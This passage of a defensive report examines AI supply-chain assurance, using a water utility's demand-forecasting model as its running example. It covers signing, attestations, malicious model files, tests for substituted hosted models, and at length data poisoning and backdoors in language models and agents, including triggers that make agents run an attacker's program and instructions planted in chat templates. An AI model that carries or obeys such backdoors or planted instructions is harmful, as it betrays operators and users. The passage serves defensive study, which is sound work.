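- strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the data contains nothing known to be compromised.

The hash check matters because some large datasets are lists of web addresses. When a listed site's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and replace the content. NSA and its partners report that an attacker could gain enough control of one such dataset to poison it for as little as $60. Hashes do not help with material that a developer collects directly from the web, because there is no approved original to compare it with. The guidance therefore advises organisations not to use such data for now if they cannot examine it properly.

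Buyers of a finished model should get assurances from its developer about the data and its sources, and a certificate that none of the data was known to be compromised. They should be cautious about any model that comes without these assurances.

The word "known" makes such a certificate much less useful, because a data company that had never examined its demand records could truthfully certify that it knew of nothing wrong with them. NSA and its partners acknowledge that filtering out bad data is a "best-effort endeavor", and say that suppliers should ideally describe their methods and provide evidence that those methods work. The pump vendor would therefore learn more by asking what checks the data company had made. It could also compare a sample of the records with figures from the water companies that serve those towns.

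### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Commercial developers have good reasons not to publish a full record. Choosing and mixing training data well is one of the main ways a company can make its model better than a competitor's. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest developers treat their data choices as a trade secret, so the most widely used models often have the least information available about their origins. A list of web sources could also help an attacker decide which sites to tamper with.

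Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. In February 2023 Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the training data. Authors relied on that disclosure when they sued the company in July. Meta's paper on Llama 2, released later that month, described the data only in general terms. In 2025 Meta won the main ruling on its use of the books, but the authors would have found it harder to bring the case if the company had not disclosed that use.

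Some developers publish their training data anyway. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released its OLMo language model in 2024 with the training code and a dataset of three trillion words and word-pieces. In 2025 a group of Swiss universities released Apertus, a language model with openly documented training data. These projects show that a team can build a useful language model and disclose its data, but neither group depends on selling its model, so a commercial developer might still lose money by doing the same.

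However, the argument about publication is only partly relevant to A4.b, which requires the supplier to be able to demonstrate its understanding. The supplier can do that privately. The vendor could show the tuning data to the water company under a confidentiality agreement, or let an independent assessor examine it and report the result. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that wants to know whether a model's data was collected under proper privacy rules. The company could accept a certificate or an outside assessment on that one question without seeing the sources.

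When a supplier leaves a field empty, CISA and its partners want the bill to state whether its author does not know the answer or is withholding it. The distinction helps a CAF assessor, because a vendor comes close to the red statement on provenance if it does not know what data it used for tuning, but not if it is withholding that information. Where the laboratory has kept its own data secret, the vendor can honestly enter only "unknown", and a confidentiality agreement with the water company would not give it anything more to disclose.

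### What a complete record leaves unknown

If the laboratory and the vendor both disclosed everything accurately, the water company could check the licences, look for suspicious sources and find out quickly whether a newly discovered fault in a dataset affected its model. It still couldn't work out from the records how the model would behave.

The Allen Institute offers a tool that searches OLMo's training data for word-for-word matches with the model's output. A match shows that the model was trained on the passage, but not that the passage caused the answer, since thousands of other documents may have changed the weights in the same way. A bill of materials also describes a system only at one moment, and Friedman and Leiserson point out that it cannot capture the behaviour of a system that keeps taking in new data or calling outside tools.

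An accurate record can also omit an important fact because nobody realised it was relevant. Several English water companies banned hosepipe use during the 2022 drought. If some of the 12 towns were under such a ban, their meters correctly recorded low demand on very hot days, and the vendor could have filled in every field of the bill accurately without mentioning the ban. The tuned model might then forecast too little demand on the next hot day without a ban, when the reservoir most needs to be full. If the water company traced the error to those readings, the vendor would have to correct the data, tune the model again and test the result, because it could not simply remove the readings from the weights as it could replace a faulty library.

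## Integrity and authenticity: what signatures and attestations can show

A bill of materials is only useful if it describes the file an operator actually has. The water company needs to know that nobody has altered the weights file on its server (its integrity) and that the file came from the vendor named on it (its authenticity). An operator must be able to attest to both to reach "achieved" under A4.b. AI models fit this indicator better than most of the others, because the methods for checking integrity and authenticity work the same way on any file, whether or not anyone can read it.

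### Hashes and signatures

The hashes in the vendor's bill of materials could come from SHA-256, a function that turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. If the research laboratory publishes the hash of its weights, the vendor can hash the file it downloaded and compare the two.

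An attacker who controls the download page can defeat this check by replacing both the file and the published hash. A digital signature is harder to fake because making one requires a secret. The laboratory creates a private key, which it keeps to itself, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone. In RSA, a widely used method, the keys are numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the hash of the file is 4. The laboratory raises the hash to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

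signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

The vendor raises the signature to the power 3 and again keeps the remainder:

16³ mod 33 = 4

This equals the hash of the vendor's copy, so the signature is valid. If an attacker changed the file so that its hash became 5, the calculation would still give 4 and the check would fail. The attacker could not sign the new hash without the private key. Anyone could work out the private key in this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, which nobody can factor in a practical time.

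The vendor must also know that the public key belongs to the laboratory. For this, it usually relies on a certificate, in which an organisation the vendor already trusts confirms who holds the key.

### Model signing in practice

A model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and the table that splits text into pieces. Signing each one separately would let an attacker mix files from different versions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group whose contributors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, recommends one signature for the whole collection:

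1. The publisher computes a hash for every file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the method works with any model format.
3. The user checks that the signature is valid and that the signer is the party it expected.
4. The user computes the hashes of its own copies and compares them with the manifest.

The Coalition advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before release. Users should check the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it.

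The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its free model-signing tool on 4 April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) says the tool supports models of any format and size. A publisher can sign with its own long-lived key, but anyone who stole that key could sign files in the publisher's name for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the Sigstore signing service instead. The publisher's training system proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. This can reveal signatures made in a company's name without permission, but only if someone watches the log.

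Short-lived certificates would not have stopped the SolarWinds intruders, who had no need to steal a key because they struck before the signing.

NVIDIA has signed every model in its own catalogue since March 2025, and the Coalition calls it the first major model repository to offer signatures at scale. When version 1.0 of the signing tool came out, Sigstore described automatic signing and checking on Hugging Face and Kaggle as something the tool could enable, so both still depended on each publisher and user. Few users seem to check, since Nguyen and colleagues found no integrity checks among the recurring patterns in code that used flagged models.

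The vendor's tuning changes the weights, so the laboratory's signature no longer matches them. The vendor should check the laboratory's signature before tuning and then sign the tuned model. The water company can verify the vendor's signature, but it must take the vendor's word that it checked the laboratory's signature, unless the vendor also passes on the original files or a signed record of the check.

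### Model files that run code

Some model files are dangerous to open. Pickle, a common format for models written in Python, stores instructions for rebuilding the model, and the loading program runs them. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or delete files. Safetensors and GGUF store only numbers and descriptive data in a fixed layout, so there are no such instructions to run in an ordinary load.

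Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of them (9.3%). OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had published some of these files, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. Pickle files also remain in older repositories because publishers often keep them after converting a model to a safer format. *PickleBall* (2025) puts downloads from repositories with both kinds of file at 1.7 billion a month.

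Scanners check model files for dangerous instructions before anyone loads them, but harmless models use some of the same instructions. Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless models, and it flagged 177 of them. Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in the popular repositories "unsafe", and the researchers counted all 21 as false alarms. Their own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in a test set and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, these rates would mean about seven false alarms for each malicious file with DITTO and about 250 with PickleScan.

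Some loaders run only instructions on an approved list. This is safer, but the loader described in *PickleBall* rejected 51 of 252 harmless models. The water company would do better to require its vendor to supply weights in a format that holds only data.

### Malicious models and packages

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models to Hugging Face, which quickly removed them. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, the scanner PickleScan had missed them, probably because they used unusual compression. PickleScan also handled damaged files differently from the programs that load them. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the model researchers examined looked like a trial of the technique.

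A more ambitious case followed in May 2026, when someone published a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that removes personal details from text, with a nearly identical model card. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the page showed 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the fake, said the numbers were almost certainly inflated. The malware came through a script in the repository, not the weights. According to The Hacker News (2026), the script fetched a data-stealing program and ran it on Windows computers. Hugging Face has since disabled access to the repository.

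A ban on pickle files would not have stopped that attack. A signature on OpenAI's original could have exposed the copy, but only to users who required OpenAI's signature, because the attacker could have signed the copy under another name.

It is hard to say how common such attacks are. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI scanned more than four million Hugging Face models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them (roughly 1.3%). Scanners often raise false alarms, so the number of actual attacks is probably much smaller.

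Attackers also target the libraries around a model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a case from late 2022, when someone uploaded a malicious package to the main Python index under the name of a component of PyTorch, a leading AI library. Some users' computers installed the package, which collected usernames and private files. In January 2025, two packages with names resembling DeepSeek's stole data from developers and were downloaded about 220 times before the index removed them. The LiteLLM release that stole cloud passwords in 2026 was harder to spot because it carried the library's real name.

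### Attestations about training

A signature alone doesn't show how a weights file was made. An attestation can provide some evidence of this by attaching signed statements to the file's hash. The Coalition describes three kinds, covering the file's identity, the process and inputs that produced it, and properties such as a test score. Each is a claim by a named party, so a user must first decide whether to trust that party.

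For the pump scheduler, the vendor's training program could hash the original weights, the demand records and the training script before training starts. When training finishes, the program would add the hash of the tuned weights and sign the whole record as an attestation, which the vendor could not later change unnoticed. If the data company withdrew a batch of records, the water company could check the attestation for that batch.

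The vendor could, however, train on different data and sign a false record from the start, because it controls the computer that makes the record. The attestation is more convincing if a cloud company runs the training and signs the record. A false record would then require the cloud company's help or a break-in to its systems. The cloud company would be vouching only for which data went into the training, not for the quality of that data.

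Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a "promotion gate", a checkpoint that every model, dataset or library must pass before it enters a trusted system. The gate checks two sets of claims:

| Claims about training | Claims about release |
|---|---|
| Datasets and their versions | Name, version and hash |
| Training code | File format |
| Software environment | Whether the files include code |
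| Training settings | Results of malware scans |
| Hardware and drivers | Results of basic tests |
| Logs, times and hashes of the results | Permissions the model needs |

The gate then allows, blocks or quarantines the component and records the reason. In one example, a team downloads a model with no named signer, in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model until someone repackages it safely or supplies the missing evidence. The team can also load the model in an isolated environment, and the gate would block it if it behaved suspiciously there.

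The paper is a proposal and reports no test results. Tan and colleagues concede that examining a file without running it cannot fully detect subtle backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. Their planned tests include backdoored models with inadequate records. The gate might quarantine these models because of gaps in the records, but a backdoored model with complete and valid records could pass.

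### Testing which hosted model is running

The customer of a hosted model has no weights file to hash. The supplier could publish a signed manifest, but the customer could not check whether the supplier's computers had loaded the files listed in the manifest.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a supplier can save money by loading a smaller model instead, or a compressed version that stores each weight less precisely. It may also switch models when demand is high. The instructions that accompany every question can change too. On three occasions in 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with altered instructions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a faulty update for the other.

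Asking the model for its name is not a reliable check. When Cai and colleagues instructed three other companies' models to call themselves LLaMA, the models usually complied.

A better method compares many answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from a service and from a reference copy of the model it claimed to run. They then counted the positions at which pairs of answers had the same word-piece:

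D = (average matches between two reference answers) + (average matches between two service answers) − 2 × (average matches between one of each)

If the service runs the same model in the same way, all three averages should be about equal, so D should be close to zero. If the first two averages are 12 matches and the third is 8, then D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 8) = 8. The tester compares this with the values that chance alone produces when both sets of answers come from the reference model.

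With about ten answers to each of 25 questions, the test detected a typical compressed or otherwise altered model 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per test, and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from Meta's published weights. Compression or a faulty setting could explain a difference, so it does not prove dishonesty. But some services' answers differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as a different model's would.

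The test is weaker in other conditions. Cai and colleagues found that it detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Detection also became harder when a supplier used a substitute model for only some of its answers.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this partial substitution. Their test runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each answer from the service is under that model:

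z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest suppliers use different settings, which tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising. The test corrects for this overall shift, then flags the service if more answers have z above 3 than honest settings would normally produce. On 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%.

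The table shows how often the test detected a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, but generated 10% of its answers with a substitute. The results in both columns are for ordinary settings and longer answers.

| Substitute | Detected with 200 questions | Detected with 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | 100% |
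| Previous release, from another supplier | 69% | 93% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% |

On short answers, Mei and colleagues' adaptations of Gao and colleagues' test and a later rival test caught none of the 10% substitutions tried with 200 requests. The new test is a clear improvement, and the supplier charged under 16 cents for 200 answers. But the last row matters to an operator, because an older release of the same model is a plausible substitute. The new test also flagged a service that openly added its own instructions to every question.

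*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest supplier might also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Ordinary questions are harder to recognise as tests.

These comparisons need a trusted copy of the model, which customers usually cannot get if the model is closed. They can still check whether the service has changed since an earlier date. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 services. Of the suppliers they contacted about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

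One method for detecting changes in hosted models costs about 14 cents a year per service and can detect very small changes, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs probabilities that only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a low-cost alternative for customers with no special access.

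The risk of substitution is greatest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models sold by three such services and found that 11 failed an identity check based on the style of their answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A failed identity check is evidence of substitution but does not prove it. Even so, an operator has little reason to take the risk when it can buy from the maker or an authorised cloud platform.

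As a stronger remedy, Cai and colleagues suggest running the model on special processors that can issue signed evidence of what they have loaded. Customers could then compare hashes much as they would for a downloaded file, but only if the supplier adopted the hardware.

### A valid signature on a backdoored model

Malicious versions of ordinary software have already been released with valid attestations. In December 2024 attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. They released the first two malicious versions through the project's own automated build system, so both carried genuine attestations of where they came from. They uploaded two later versions with a stolen access token, and those had no attestations. A user who required attestations would have rejected only the later two.

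Investigators could find the miner by reading the code. Suppose instead that someone had planted misleading examples in the research laboratory's training data, and that the laboratory had unknowingly trained and signed a backdoored model. The vendor would find matching hashes and a valid signature. The training attestation could also be accurate, since it would list the dataset the laboratory used. If the backdoor survived tuning, the vendor would sign the model again and deliver it to the water company, which could truthfully attest that the file was authentic and unaltered since the vendor signed it.

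## How hidden behaviour enters through data and weights

Planting misleading examples in the laboratory's training data would be data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The change may affect everything the model does, or it may be a backdoor, which affects the model's behaviour only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Someone who controls the training or can edit the finished weights can also create a backdoor without altering anyone else's data.

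### How a backdoor differs from a fault or a malicious file

Take the small model that warned of pump failures from temperature and vibration. Suppose it has one more input, t, which is 1 when the readings contain a certain pattern and 0 otherwise:

score = w₁ × temperature + w₂ × vibration + w₃ × t + b

An attacker adds training examples in which the pattern appears and the pump is about to fail, but labels the pump as fine. Training makes w₃ strongly negative, so the model raises no alarm when the pattern appears. In every unpoisoned example t is 0, so w₃ doesn't affect the score and the model passes any test that uses only ordinary readings.

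Honest examples don't correct w₃ during training either. The size of each correction depends on

∂L/∂w₃ = ∂L/∂score × t

which is 0 whenever t is 0. A million more honest examples would leave the backdoor as strong as before. A large model has no separate weight for the trigger, so honest examples can weaken a backdoor there, but often only slowly.

The demand records from towns under a hosepipe ban would cause an ordinary, unintended fault, which the water company could find by testing the model on hot days without a ban. With a backdoor, an attacker has chosen a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that a harmless mistake in building a model could also produce backdoor-like behaviour.

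A backdoor consists of ordinary weights, so an analyst cannot read it as they could read malicious code in a pickle file. Converting the model to a safer file format does not remove it.

### A model trained by someone else

Training a large model is expensive, so many organisations pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined what a dishonest trainer could do to a customer who checks a model's accuracy before accepting it. The researchers first trained a model to read handwritten digits but misread those marked with a trigger, a single bright pixel in the corner. The model misread more than 99% of the marked digits as the attacker intended, and its error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

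The next experiment used 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The triggers were pictures about the size of a sticky note, meant to make the model mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Marked stop signs misread as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

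When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, the model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who tested the models only on ordinary signs would have had little reason to reject them.

An attacker can also start from a model that someone else has trained. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned backdoors into five open-weight models. The models then inserted malicious code into particular software projects and otherwise behaved normally. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reported in November 2026 that Microsoft researchers had created a backdoor by changing a handful of dormant neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers. In the pump example, a dishonest employee at the laboratory or the vendor could do the same.

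### A public dataset altered after publication

The $60 estimate that NSA and its partners repeat comes from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. An attacker could have spent that sum on enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images.

The researchers bought some of the domains and counted requests to find out whether people still downloaded such datasets. They served no images. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

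The study also showed that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia would copy each article into its regular public snapshots. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before the copy stays in that snapshot permanently. The maintainers of six of the study's ten datasets adopted hashes, but hashes don't help with Wikipedia, because the false edit is already in the official copy.

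Developers also collect text directly from millions of websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attacker could get a comment on a web page into a language model's training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number is the share of pages with comments, the second is the chance that the comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and the third is the chance that the text passes the developer's quality filters. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages, of which about 6,300 would have comments. Automated posting makes that feasible. Graf and colleagues simulated the process without posting anything on real websites. Another developer's filters could give a different result.

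### How much poison is enough

The target of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text.

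Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

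For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion word-pieces in the training data, or 0.00016%. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The result fits the small pump model, in which extra honest examples do not remove the backdoor.

However, the study's backdoor produced gibberish, which is much less dangerous than a harmful command. The study also left out most of the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, so it does not establish that the backdoor would reach users. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

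Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They trained models on 100 billion word-pieces, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a string of unusual characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name. The table shows how often the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

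| Model size | File-path trigger | Unusual-character trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks. Developers therefore can't rely on clean training at the end to remove a backdoor.

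The number of documents mattered much more here than the 250 result might suggest, so an attacker can't count on 250 documents to implant every kind of behaviour. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the unusual-character trigger worked on only 1.4% of tasks, compared with 20.0% at the full dose in the same series of single runs. Writing the poison differently reduced the file-path result for the largest model from 92.7% to 3.2%.

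Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues found the opposite in models with up to 1.3 billion weights, which they trained to favour one brand over another. In their largest model, poisoning raised the preference by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean tuning. In their smallest, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. One possible reason is that a brand preference has no trigger, so ordinary examples can correct it. All of these models are much smaller than today's leading ones, and it is unclear which trend would continue at larger sizes.

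### Bought tuning data

A vendor can introduce a backdoor into a sound model by tuning it on poisoned data. Souly and colleagues tuned an eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, and raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

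They note that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply developers with tuning data, but that few researchers have studied how practical this would be. In the pump example, an employee of the data company could add false records that pair a rare sequence of readings with low demand. Each record could look plausible on its own, so a reviewer reading a sample might see nothing wrong.

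*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can also lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

### A model derived from a compromised one

A developer who adapts a compromised model may pass the backdoor on without knowing it. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored American sign model to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean images. The new model was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model without the backdoor retrained in the same way. When the researchers strengthened the backdoor before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger, but also to 68.3% on ordinary signs. Leaving the earlier layers unchanged probably helped the backdoor survive, and the result does not show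 how much would survive if the pump vendor's tuning changed every weight.

A model can also inherit behaviour from text that another model has written. Cloud and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Nief, Fu and colleagues described and repeated their set-up in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything other than numbers, and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before, although the training data never mentioned them.

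In the original experiments, the transfer worked when teacher and student came from the same base model. The usual explanation is that whatever gives the teacher its preference for cats also slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student with the same starting weights can learn to copy those numbers by making a similar change to its own weights, which also gives it the preference. In a model with different weights, the change needed to copy the numbers may not produce a preference for cats.

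*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires shared starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of preferences for three animals between two unrelated model families. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between unrelated models, but it was much weaker. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

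| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical (median) rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect is also fragile. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student model named wolves 50.4% of the time when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but only 12.9% without them. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights instead of adding a small set of new ones, though Tang and colleagues saw transfer after fully retraining a small model.

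A preference for wolves is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers have passed backdoors between models in the same way. A vendor should therefore be most careful when tuning a model on text generated by another model with the same starting weights. DeepSeek's Llama-based version of R1 learned from the output of a model with different starting weights, so these results suggest that it would have inherited little hidden behaviour this way. None of these studies tested a model that forecasts water demand.

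### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Researchers made all the backdoors described so far, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker training a backdoor into a widely used model. Carlini and colleagues looked for real cases of their domain-buying attack. In an older dataset they found one domain that had changed hands and served different images, but its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found no sign of the attack in LAION-400M. Their search used data from 2021 and 2022 and covered only this method.

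Attackers may have easier options than poisoning training data. Someone who poisons web pages has to wait for a developer to collect them, train a model and release it, and can't be sure the poison will survive. Some developers use software to rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish-type poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. An attacker who wants to control an agent may only need to hide instructions in an email, as in CAISI's hijacking tests.

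A recent case on Hugging Face shows that an attack can take little effort. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security site malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories in November and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. The attackers hid instructions in the chat template, a short script that prepares each conversation for the model. Two of the models began every answer with a command that would install spyware if the user ran it. One account set up both models and activated the attack within four days.

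In the other three models, the words "What is" in a user's message triggered instructions for any agent that could run commands. Anyone who opened the template could read these instructions, though a user might mistake their effect for a backdoor in the weights. The scan did not test the weights, so it does not measure how many models have learned backdoors.

The argument that attackers have easier options is strongest for criminals who want money quickly. To be rated "achieved", an operator must also plan for capable, well-resourced attackers, including states, which can wait. The SolarWinds intruders exploited only a small share of the customers they reached, and a backdoor with the right trigger would allow even narrower targeting. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the file-path trigger worked just as well on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data, so an attacker would need only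 the target's name, not access to its computers. A state that could compel or infiltrate a model's maker could insert a backdoor without planting poisoned data on the web.

States use easier methods too, and the SolarWinds intruders succeeded with ordinary code. But the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence about states than about criminals, because a state has more reason to keep a backdoor unused until it matters. An operator that plans only for common attacks can sensibly deal with malicious files and libraries first, but one that plans for a hostile state should also take backdoors seriously, especially in agents that can run commands. The pump forecaster is a less useful target, because it only produces numbers and the attacker would have to get the trigger into its meter readings or weather data. Even so, a forecast far too low on a hot afternoon could empty the reservoir.

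## What testing and inspecting a model can establish

The water company could look for a backdoor by testing how the forecasting model behaves or by inspecting its weights. It could also retrain the model to try to remove any backdoor it had not found. Each method finds or removes some backdoors, but none can show that a large model is free of them.

### What a clean test result means

Suppose the company runs n independent tests and every forecast is acceptable. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

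(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. The model makes 8,760 forecasts a year, so this result is still consistent with two or three bad forecasts a year. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests with no failures.

The bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the inputs the model will meet in use. Past hourly readings meet neither condition well. Ten thousand consecutive hours cover less than 14 months, which may include only one summer. A week-long heatwave accounts for 168 of those hours, but they are so similar that they provide little more than one test of how the model handles heat.

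An attacker can also choose an input that ordinary use would almost never produce. Suppose the trigger in a language model is a particular string of three tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The number of possible strings is

100,000³ = 10¹⁵

so a random three-token string would match the trigger once in 10¹⁵ tries. At a million tries a second, a tester would need about 32 years on average. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but much harder if it writes code with a subtle security flaw.

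Real triggers are often less exact than this calculation assumes. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off backdoors in two models with seven billion weights. If one particular token were enough, a random three-token string would contain it about once in 33,000 tries, a number a tester could feasibly run. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further so that inexact versions of the trigger no longer work.

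Testing is also more useful against a trigger that is likely to occur in the operator's normal work. One of Hu and colleagues' triggers was any file path containing a particular company's name. If that company tried the agent on copies of its own files in an isolated environment, it would have a good chance of seeing the harmful command, while other customers would see nothing unusual. An operator's own tests can therefore reveal something that the supplier's tests miss, unless the attacker has added another condition that the tests won't meet, such as a date after they finish.

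### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from every practical test. The dishonest training procedure produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly and make the model give a different answer. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the procedure's models from honestly trained ones appreciably better than by guessing. "Efficient" excludes methods that would take far too long, such as trying every possible key.

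The proof has two main parts, which differ in how much the tester can see.

| | Tester can only send inputs and read answers | Tester has the complete model |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) | Certain networks with one hidden layer and random inner weights |
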